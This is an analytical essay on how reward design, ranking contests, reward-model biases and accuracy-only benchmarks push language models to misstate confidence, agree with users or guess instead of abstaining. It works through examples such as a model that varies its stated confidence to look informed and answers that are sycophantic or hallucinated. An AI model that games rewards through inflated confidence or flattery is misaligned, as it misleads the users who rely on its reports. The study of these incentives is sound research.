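Concern for reputation pulls forecasts toward the public mean, and competition pushes them away from it. A designer might hope to combine the two so that they cancel. Marinovic and colleagues worked out what happens when forecasters have both motives. Let θ be the weight on reputation divided by the weight on competition, so that θ = 0 is a pure contest. For t = v = 1, the equilibrium weight on the signal is

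(√(5 − 4θ) − 1) / 2.

| θ | Weight on the signal | Forecast when s = 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Forecasts are honest only at θ = 0.25. Below that, forecasters exaggerate, and above it they shade their forecasts more as θ rises, until at θ = 1 the forecasts contain no private information.

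The right balance also depends on how much the forecasters know. In general, honesty requires θ = tv / (2(t + v)). Suppose a designer sets θ at 0.25, which is correct for t = v = 1, and uses the same reward on a topic where the private signals are only a quarter as precise. The correct value for that topic is 0.1, and above 0.16 forecasters can no longer reveal their signals through forecasts of this kind. The setting that produces perfect honesty on the first topic therefore makes forecasts coarse or uninformative on the second. A language model knows much more about some topics than others, so no single setting would suit all the questions it answers.

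### Extreme reports as a display of ability

The forecasters who shade their reports to protect their reputations don't know how talented they are. When forecasters do know, the less talented ones can impress a grader by making their reports vary more than their information supports. This makes them look talented because good forecasters have better information, which justifies moving further from what the public already believes, so their honest reports vary more.

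Suppose v = 1 and a forecaster is equally likely to be good, with signals of precision 4, or poor, with signals of precision 0.25. Honest forecasts have a variance of 0.8 if the forecaster is good and 0.2 if poor. If the grader expects honesty, a forecast exactly at the public mean lowers the grader's probability that the forecaster is good from 0.5 to 0.33, while a forecast one point above the mean raises it to 0.77. These figures apply before growth is known, but Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that forecasters still have an incentive to exaggerate when the grader will later compare the forecast with actual growth.

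Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, was the first to model forecasters who know their own ability. He found that analysts shade their forecasts toward earlier expectations and copy one another, so knowing one's ability doesn't always lead to exaggeration. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, found that a manager who wants to seem a fast learner at first exaggerates his own information when investing, but later becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when new information arrives.

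The market in Prendergast and Stole's model never finds out whether the manager was right. The manager therefore has no reason to be cautious for fear of being proved wrong, and the market judges ability by boldness. Human raters who can't check an answer are in a similar position to the market. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) cites a 2004 model by Levy in which experts also move away from what the evaluator already believes.

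The earlier yes-or-no example, with a prior of 0.8 for A, shows how caution combines with the wish to display ability. This time the reporters know whether they are good or bad. A good reporter's signal is right 90% of the time, while a bad reporter's is no better than chance. A good reporter whose signal points to B believes that A is right with probability 0.31. A bad reporter believes the probability is 0.8 whatever the signal.

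If all reporters named the answer they thought more likely, only good ones would say B. Saying B would then prove that a reporter was good even if B was wrong, so bad reporters would say it too. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in the most informative equilibrium, good reporters follow their signals and bad ones say B some of the time. With these numbers, a bad reporter says B about 19% of the time, despite believing that A is four times as likely. This is contrarianism, since the reporter departs from the consensus only because doing so can make them look knowledgeable.

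Good reporters can be contrarian as well. If the grader's prior for A is 0.95, a good reporter with a signal for B still thinks A is right with probability 0.68 but reports B.

Even so, the listener is better off than in the original example, where every reporter says A. Here, a listener who hears "B" should lower the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.51, because some of the reporters who say B are confident enough to contradict a strong prior, even though others are bluffing.

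Language models often have some internal information about whether they know an answer, so they may resemble reporters who know their ability. If a reward model has learned that well-informed responses come with confidence anywhere from 5% to 99%, while poorly informed ones stay near the average, a model that truthfully states 70% on every obscure question will look poorly informed. It could earn more reward by alternating at random between 45% and 95%. Under the Brier score, this alternation would raise the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.27. Whether training would produce this behavior depends on what the reward model has learned.

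### Which training set-ups are contests

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that if experts' signals are independent and their payoffs depend on everyone's ability, each expert still reports as if there were no others, so caring about rivals does not by itself create a contest. The result does not cover markets in which the expert with the best reputation takes everything. Competition leads reporters to exaggerate only if they are rewarded for coming first, or at least for ranking higher, and there is some uncertainty about the outcome when they commit to a number.

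Training against a fixed reward model doesn't meet this description, because a response's reward depends only on that response and stays the same if the others improve. GRPO subtracts a group average from the scores, but this doesn't replace them with ranks. Using a fixed reward model to choose the best of several responses also leaves the incentive unchanged, because the response with the highest possible score would be chosen whatever the other responses were.

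Some recent training methods reward a response according to its rank among other responses. *ArenaRL* (2026) compares responses sampled from the same model, and its round-robin version scores each response by the share of the others it beats. *ArenaFlow* (2026) runs a knockout tournament and gives the best response a reward of 1, the worst 0, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. Both papers apply their methods to open-ended tasks, where it is hard to score each response reliably by itself.

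Applying the same method to confidence reports would cause a problem. Suppose several responses give the same answer with different stated confidence, and the grader ranks them by Brier score. Let p be the probability that the answer is right and F the share of the other responses that state lower confidence. If the answer is right, a response beats the less confident ones, and if it is wrong it beats the more confident ones. Its expected win rate is

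pF + (1 − p)(1 − F) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)F,

which increases with F whenever p is above one half. With p = 0.7, the most confident response expects a win rate of 0.7 and the least confident 0.3. Ranking has turned a strictly proper score into one that rewards the most extreme report, even though the grader has a perfect answer key.

The average reward wouldn't reveal the problem. When every response becomes more extreme, the average win rate stays at one half, just as the two forecasters who both report 1 still win half the time. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which uses tournament rewards to train models to write long answers, relies on separate tests rather than the reward curve to decide whether training has converged, because the responses being compared keep changing.

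Self-play preference training is also a contest. As *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, it treats people's comparisons as a game between two models, each trying to write the response that a judge prefers, instead of fitting a reward model to those comparisons. *S-SPPO* (2026) uses the expected win rate as the payoff, so one side's gain is the other's loss. One reason for this approach, given in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), is that a reward model fixed in advance becomes out of date as the trained model's responses change. Over three rounds of such training, the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against GPT-4o rose from about 32% to 45%.

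In equilibrium, no rival beats the trained model more than half the time, but the trained model need not be truthful. Suppose the judge has an answer key and prefers the response with the better Brier score. A rival could beat an honest model in most comparisons by giving the same answers but stating 100% wherever the honest model's confidence was above one half and 0% wherever it was below. A judge without an answer key judges the text alone, so the result depends on which wording it prefers.

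Best-of-n selection becomes a contest when developers choose responses by their results. Suppose a model gives the same answer three times, with confidence of 60%, 70% and 80%, and the answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. The developers check the answer, keep the response with the best Brier score and fine-tune the model on it. They keep the 80% response if the answer is right and the 60% response if it is wrong, so they never keep the truthful 70% response. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) also samples several responses, but treats choosing among them as a game and looks for a mixture of responses that does well against any single alternative. This selection happens after training, so it gives the model no incentive unless developers later train on the chosen responses.

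Developers compete on leaderboards and can adjust their models to rank higher. Gambling on extreme reports helps less as the number of questions grows, because luck matters less, but a competitor who is slightly behind may still have reason to take the risk. Companies also compete for users, who may never find out whether an answer was right. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models that compete for audiences, argues that a model can be untruthful simply because that increases approval or engagement.

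### Contests that keep reports honest

A contest can reward honesty if it picks the winner partly at random. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can make the truthful report strictly best in every case. Their alternative is a lottery in which a better score improves the chance of winning. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

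1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score. If that score is strictly proper, the truthful report is best whatever the others do. Suppose the two forecasters who believe 0.7 are each scored by one minus the Brier penalty. When both are honest, each wins with probability 0.5. If one switches to reporting 1, their expected score falls from 0.79 to 0.70 and their chance of winning falls to 0.455.

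Subtracting the rivals' average avoids a bias that arises when each score is instead divided by the total to make the chances sum to 1. The total differs between outcomes, so a point of score is worth more when everyone does badly. With division, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and faces an honest rival at 0.7 would do best by reporting about 0.625. Witkowski and colleagues describe the general effect as a bias toward the less likely outcome.

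The lottery depends heavily on luck. With n forecasters, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of ten wins at most a fifth of the time. To reduce luck's role, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 1.

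Frongillo and colleagues calculate that, under the original guarantee, picking a forecaster within 0.1 of the best accuracy from a field of 100 would require about a million questions. The basketball contest had 442 entrants but only the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. Frongillo and colleagues also prove that the lotteries need fewer questions than the original analysis suggested, though the number still grows slightly faster than the number of entrants.

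They then propose a design in which the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants, as it would if everyone were honest. It chooses the winner with a standard online-learning algorithm whose output changes only slightly with any single report. The design is approximately truthful, meaning that any report more than a set distance from the forecaster's belief is worse for the forecaster than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

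Both designs for many questions assume the questions are independent. This is doubtful for a benchmark in which one missing fact may affect dozens of answers. If every question were a copy of the first, the extra ones would add no information about who was more accurate. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that correlation between questions is less of a problem when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast, because they can take it into account.

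Developers fine-tuning a model don't usually need a single winner, since they can reward each response according to its own score. The lottery is more useful when only one competitor can win, for example when a company uses a forecasting test to choose which model to deploy.

### Choosing between two chatbots

Hörner and Onuchic show that making a grader choose between two competitors can also undo herding toward the grader's expectations. In their model, a judge asks two chatbots the same question and must pick one. The correct answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One chatbot has the exact answer and the other has no information about it. Each is rewarded only for being picked, while the judge wants to pick the informed one. The judge has a rough estimate of the answer that is off by at most a known amount, so the judge can rule out any answer farther from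 the estimate than that.

Suppose the informed chatbot tells the truth and the judge's own estimate is off by at most 0.5. If the judge can rule out one answer, the other must be right. If both are plausible and the judge tosses a coin, the uninformed chatbot does best with a moderate answer, which gives it the familiar incentive to say what the grader already expects. An answer of 0 seems plausible half the time and wins with probability 0.25, while an answer of 1 seems plausible only a quarter of the time and wins with probability 0.125.

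The judge can remove the informed chatbot's incentive to misreport by favouring the more extreme answer whenever both are plausible. In the equilibrium that Hörner and Onuchic construct, this preference is just strong enough to make every answer equally good for the uninformed chatbot, which spreads its answers evenly over the range. The informed chatbot then does best by telling the truth. The judge picks it 79% of the time, and no other equilibrium or set of rules fixed in advance would do better.

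When both answers are plausible, they are equally likely to be right, so the judge loses nothing by favouring the extreme one and can keep to this policy without having promised to. In models of reputation, however, two reporters who seem equally well informed must receive the same reward. A reward model that scores each response by how well informed it appears has the same restriction, so it would bring back the incentive to give moderate answers.

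The result assumes that exactly one chatbot is better informed and that both chatbots know which one. It also requires the judge to have some independent knowledge and to favour extreme answers by an amount that depends on how accurate that knowledge is. There are also worse equilibria, including one in which both chatbots' answers are unrelated to the truth and the judge picks at random.

The informed chatbot can still be truthful when some of these assumptions are relaxed, for example when its information is imperfect and the other chatbot has a noisier version of it. The uninformed chatbot's behavior depends more on the assumptions. If correct answers are more concentrated around the middle, it may avoid extreme answers. It also gives more moderate answers if it starts with the better reputation, because it can rely on the judge to pick it when both seem plausible.

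Hörner and Onuchic's model most closely resembles a side-by-side test of two systems, only one of which has access to the relevant documents. Two responses sampled from a single language model usually draw on the same information, so comparing them does not pit an informed system against an uninformed one. The chatbots in Hörner and Onuchic's model also state answers without reporting their confidence. If the uninformed chatbot reported its confidence truthfully, it would reveal that it was guessing and have no chance of being picked, whereas it wins 21% of the time by inventing a plausible answer.

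## Checking what human raters and reward models pay for

A developer who fine-tunes a model on human feedback rarely knows in advance how the reward depends on stated confidence, because nobody wrote a formula for it. The developer can measure this by changing only the stated confidence in a response and recording how the reward changes. Repeating this for many right and wrong answers gives estimates of f(c) and g(c), the rewards for stating confidence c in a right answer and in a wrong one.

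Suppose that raising the stated confidence from 50% to 90% increases the average reward for right answers by 0.6 and lowers it for wrong ones by 0.4. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating 90% gives a higher expected reward than stating 50% when 0.6p > 0.4(1 − p), or p > 0.4. If the higher number also raises the reward for wrong answers, stating 90% gives a higher expected reward for every p, and training pushes the model to state it on every question.

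Comparing two levels of stated confidence shows whether the higher or lower one earns more reward, but only a finer scale can show whether a model with p = 0.7 does best by stating 70%. The edit should change only the stated confidence. Replacing "50%" with "90%" does this, but adding "I'm not entirely sure, but" also makes the response longer, and some reward models penalise length.

### The first tests

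In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average. Openings that stressed certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored −1.86. The averages don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they measure only the model's reaction to wording.

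Zhou and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias in the preference data behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengthened phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so the raters disliked hedging but did not prefer emphasis. This comparison is weaker evidence than an edit to a single response, because the hedged texts may also have been worse answers.

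Such grading rewards high confidence even without a preference for emphasis, because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment with 25 participants, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When an answer was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, repeated the test with numerical confidence scores. They used pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which one response of each pair is labelled as better. They appended either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same response. The reward models consistently favoured the high score, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair.

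They proposed two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on copies of each response with high and low scores attached, so that it learns to prefer the high score on responses people chose and the low score on responses people rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5).

Here r̂ is the reward model's score for the response without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of these scores, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. High confidence therefore raises the reward for an above-average response and lowers it for a below-average one.

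Leng and colleagues compared five versions of Llama3-8B, a small open model. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered directly:

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human-feedback training | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| Standard training | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| Standard, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% |
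| Retrained reward model | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
| Adjusted reward | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

When prompts asked for confidence and the uncorrected reward model graded the replies, the model's confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Both corrections reduced ECE, but neither raised AUROC above its level before training. They seem to have brought the model's overall confidence closer to its accuracy without making that confidence a better guide to which answers were right. They helped little on arithmetic problems that the model had to answer without working through the steps, where it got only about one in nine right and ECE stayed at 0.80 or higher.

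Neither correction makes the truthful report the best one. The adjusted reward is still linear in the report, like the rule that gives +c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. The best report is therefore 100% for a response likely to score above average and 0% for one likely to score below it.

Retraining the reward model causes a similar problem. If people would choose a certain kind of response with probability q, the training loss is smallest when a high confidence score gets log(q/(1 − q)) more reward than a low one. This difference is positive whenever q exceeds one half, so a response only slightly more likely to be chosen than rejected still gets more reward with the high score.

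### Reward models in 2026

The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the top model on the RewardBench2 leaderboard. They had each model score answers in the form "The answer is X" and again with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. A good reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong one.

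To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal activations over hedged responses and over plain ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents hedging. They removed the part of every activation along this direction before computing the reward. The table gives results before and after the correction on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

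| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to plain wrong answer | Prefers hedged right answer to plain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% → 48.9% | 46.0% → 50.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% → 82.9% | 30.9% → 78.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% → 69.7% | 55.6% → 79.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% → 80.4% | 56.8% → 81.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% → 47.1% | 46.3% → 73.0% |

Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B, which topped the leaderboard, preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged right one more than half the time. Across four datasets, hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. DeBERTa, the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, had the smallest drop, 9.4 points, but it is much less accurate than the others, so it had less accuracy to lose. The bias was not universal, since AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred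 hedged wrong answers 63% of the time on one dataset.

After the correction, the average drop was below two points for every reward model, and accuracy on RewardBench2 was unchanged at 70.1%. The reward for hedging also depended more on whether the model ranked the right answer first. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the right answer higher than the hedged version on 99.7% of the MMLU questions where it ranked that answer first, and on 98.6% of those where it ranked a wrong answer higher. After the correction, these rates fell to 65.4% and 33.7%.

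Removing a direction completely can also destroy useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the label that earned the most reward correlated with correctness. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for Skywork-Llama-8B from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing half as much left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35. A developer therefore has to tune the correction to each reward model.

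A reward model that penalizes hedging doesn't always make the trained model overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one such reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, and the Llama model's average stated confidence stayed at about 0.80. This may be because the prompts seldom asked for a confidence report. Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence stopped being useful when a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for it.

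Lamparth and colleagues then added a penalty for long responses. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens as intended, but stated confidence rose to 0.84, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Hedges add length, so a length penalty discourages them.

They call this reward bias substitution, and they prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish it from a successful correction. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they reviewed reported enough evidence to tell the two apart. They recommend training a model against the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to choose among sampled responses, and then measuring length, confidence, agreement with users and accuracy. They also recommend repeating this with at least two starting models. Most of the hedging results in *One Bias After Another* come from fixed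 comparisons, so they don't establish that a model trained on the corrected reward would report its confidence truthfully.

### A direct taste for confidence

A grader who rewards confident wording itself creates a third kind of distortion. The reward doesn't depend on what the report reveals about the model's knowledge, as it would if the grader were judging reputation, and the model has no rival to beat. DeVilling (2025) argues on philosophical grounds in *The Polite Liar* that human-feedback training works this way, because raters reward the impression of reliability. Theaccount draws on Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. Zhou and colleagues' preference data provide narrower evidence, since raters disliked hedging but showed no liking for emphasis.

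Suppose a grader subtracts the Brier penalty but adds a bonus of kc for stating confidence c. The expected reward is

−(c − p)² − p(1 − p) + kc,

which is highest at c = p + k/2, or at 1 if that is lower. With k = 0.2, the best report is ten points too high on every question, up to the limit of 100%. If the grader has no accuracy term at all, the best report is always 100%.

Low-probability answers help tell the three distortions apart. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the grader expects only 20% of answers on that topic to be right, herding toward the grader's expectation would lower the reported confidence, and a contest between Brier scores would push it toward 0. A taste for confidence would raise it, to 40% in the example.

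A reputational grader who learns the outcome thinks less of a reporter who was confident and wrong, while a grader who simply likes confidence still rewards it. The effect of retraining the reward model also depends on which explanation is right. Raters who infer knowledge from confidence have reason to discount it once every response sounds confident, but raters who simply like the wording will keep rating it highly, and the retrained model will still reward it.

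Fein and colleagues' results for Skywork-Llama-8B come close to such a test. Even when the model ranked a wrong answer above the right one, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one 98.6% of the time. A grader judging knowledge should have preferred a hedge on an answer it rated as probably wrong. This points to a preference for plain wording, although the reward model's ranking is only a rough guide to the probability it assigned to the answer.

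Standard human-feedback training limits the effect of such a preference by penalising departures from the starting model. If β is the penalty's strength, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. So if hedging always lowers the reward by d, training multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(−d/β), whether or not the answer is right.

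Suppose a model originally hedges on 40% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and d/β = 2. After training, it hedges on 8.3% of wrong answers and 3.3% of right ones. A hedge is now slightly stronger evidence that an answer is wrong, but about 92% of wrong answers have no hedge, up from 60%. The AUROC of hedging falls from 0.60 to 0.525.

Current models show a similar pattern. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that, when nobody asked for their confidence, they hedged on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. The study tested models only after training, so it can't show how much of this pattern came from the reward.

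### Agreement with the user

A user who states an opinion before asking a question gives the model information about what they expect to hear. Agreeing with that opinion, often called sycophancy, is the closest observed parallel to herding on the grader's prior. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which human annotators preferred agreeable responses to correct ones at significant rates.

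Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models do the same. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest. They then added the user's suggestion, in the form "I think the answer is X", and scored the answers again. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured it 58% of the time.

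Removing an "agreement direction" worked less well than removing the hedging direction. On MMLU, it cut AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But on questions that this reward model would otherwise have got wrong, it cut agreement with correct suggestions from 83% to 37%. On arithmetic problems, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. Users are often right, so a reward model that ignores their suggestions loses information.

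These experiments show that reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with the user, but there are several possible reasons. The reward model may treat the user's opinion as evidence. It may have ranked the right answer first by only a small margin, so a reliable user's suggestion could reasonably change the order. It may also score responses on how well informed they seem, with the user's opinion as the prior, as in the models of reputation. Or it may have learned that people like to be agreed with.

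Selecting questions that the reward model can answer makes the last explanation, a fixed taste for agreement, more plausible but doesn't establish it. A better test would put the correct answer in the grader's prompt. Agreeing with a user who is known to be wrong should then lower a reporter's reputation, but a grader with a taste for agreement would still reward it. Varying the user's expertise would also help, because the first two explanations predict more agreement with an expert than with a novice, while a fixed taste predicts the same amount with both.

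*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to bias in the preference data, which optimisation then strengthens. This can happen without any concern for reputation, as long as agreeable responses score higher on average in the starting model's output. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is chosen to stop training from increasing agreement while changing the resulting model as little as possible. This remedy requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

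A length penalty might also encourage agreement, and an agreement penalty might encourage longer responses. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people describing personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Responses that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In their own training run, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to users.

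The right remedy depends on why the grader rewards agreement. If the grader does so only because it lacks the answer, giving it an answer key and a scoring rule fixed in advance removes the incentive to misreport. If it favours agreement for its own sake, an answer key helps only if it replaces the grader's judgement.

### Rewarding answers that listeners rightly accept

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) describes listener-aware fine-tuning, which uses a listener's reaction to a model's confidence as part of the reward. It rewards the model when the listener accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. The model can convey confidence through numbers, hedges, tone or detail, as long as the listener interprets it correctly.

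They sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions from Mistral-7B, a small open model. A second copy of the model acted as the listener. They removed the answer from each response, so that the listener had to judge the wording, and asked for the probability that it would accept the answer. Probabilities above 0.66, the median, counted as acceptance. They then compared responses to the same question using this ranking:

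- A right answer that the listener accepts ties with a wrong answer that it rejects.
- Both are better than a right answer that it rejects.
- A wrong answer that it accepts is worst.

They trained the model to prefer the better response in each pair. The AUROC of the listener's acceptance probability rose from 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.58 for a version trained only to prefer right answers. ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.12. The model also declined 25% of test questions, up from 1%, although the training data contained no refusals. Before training, it had been less accurate on the questions it later declined.

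The improvement carried over to people. Five annotators judged each version's answers to 100 questions, skipping any question they could already answer. They accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model and 32 from the original. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, at 30 for the trained model and 31 for the original. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model had learned more than the quirks of one artificial listener.

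To see when this reward favours the truth, give 1 point for a right answer accepted or a wrong answer rejected, 0 for a wrong answer accepted, and b for a right answer rejected, with b between 0 and 1. Wording that persuades the listener to accept earns p on average. Wording that leads to rejection earns pb + (1 − p). Persuasive wording is therefore better when

p > 1/(2 − b),

or above two thirds if b is 0.5.

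Reporting confidence truthfully is best for every p only if the listener accepts answers at the same cut-off. If the listener instead requires 80%, a model with p = 0.7 does better by stating 81% than by stating 70%. Matching cut-offs make the reward proper but not strictly proper, because a model with p = 0.7 earns the same by stating 99% as by stating 70% when the listener accepts both.

Using several listeners with different cut-offs doesn't necessarily help. If b is the same for all of them, a model with p = 0.7 should state 100% to persuade as many listeners as possible. But if each listener's value of b matches that listener's own cut-off, the truthful report is best for all of them, and strictly best when their cut-offs cover the whole range.

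LACIE ranks the outcomes without giving b a value, but its comparisons imply a cut-off. If each sampled answer to a question is right with probability p, a persuasive response beats a doubtful one when both are right (probability p²) and loses whenever the persuasive one is wrong (probability 1 − p). The other pairs tie. Persuasive wording therefore wins more often than it loses when p² > 1 − p, which means p is above about 0.62. The listener's threshold of 0.66 is close to this, but it came from the median of the listener's judgements, which need not match the confidence the model states.

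Because of the tie at the top of the ranking, training could also encourage a model to give wrong answers deliberately. A model can earn almost the full point by giving an answer that it has good reason to think is wrong and sounding doubtful, while an honest attempt with p = 0.7 earns 0.7 when b is 0.5. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found generally comparable accuracy on the questions that the model still answered, so this did not visibly happen in their experiments.

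The method also depends on hedges appearing in the right places, because listeners react to them whether or not they are warranted. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions when it didn't hedge and 34% when it hedged every wrong contribution and no correct ones. When the AI used its own uncertainty to decide where to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct contributions, and acceptance of those contributions dropped from 87% to 49%.

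Unlike the fixed listener in LACIE, people also change how they interpret confidence. Zhou and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. Participants whose assistant gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds made the right decision in 86% of the later rounds in which its wording was accurate. Participants whose assistant was accurate throughout averaged 97%. The first group also relied on hedged answers more often, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

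## When only right answers earn credit

Grading against an answer key avoids human raters' bias toward confident wording. But developers usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday the model doesn't know. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

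This reward also does not depend on stated confidence, so other factors determine how much confidence the model expresses. These may include the starting model's habits, the tone of the reasoning that tends to lead to right answers, and any reward model that developers use alongside the answer key.

Rewarding only right answers puts abstaining at a disadvantage, and training soon makes it rare. In *TruthRL* (2025) and *KARL* (2026), two studies of how to train models to abstain, abstention fell almost to zero when the reward only separated right answers from everything else. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group. If the group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, they all have the same reward and none becomes more likely. Once the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions are below average and become less likely.

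### How accuracy scores favour models that guess

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument from training to evaluation. Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Some begin in pretraining, because fitting a model to text can't teach it arbitrary facts that the text rarely repeats. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model with only pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

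Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms. If those scores measure only accuracy, developers have a reason to prefer the version that guesses, even if they never train on the benchmark.

Results from two OpenAI models show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction to guess because only right answers earn credit.

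| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. About 43% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave without being told to guess were right, compared with only about 9% of the extra answers it gave when told to, so its earlier abstentions were well placed.

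Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to find out how common this kind of scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The tenth was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real user requests out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a guess may still score better than "I don't know".

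The survey covers the scores that leaderboards feature most, and there are exceptions outside them. HELM, a large collection of tests behind one of the leaderboards, includes questions whose correct answer is "I don't know." The survey also doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to these scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure to guess.

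### The threshold for abstaining

Giving partial credit for abstaining changes the best response. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p on average, so it is better than abstaining only when p > t.

Deducting points for errors has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, the expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p). This is positive when p > L/(1 + L), so a threshold of t requires a penalty of

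L = t/(1 − t).

With this penalty, the expected score for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t). This is the first score minus t, divided by 1 − t so that a right answer still earns 1.

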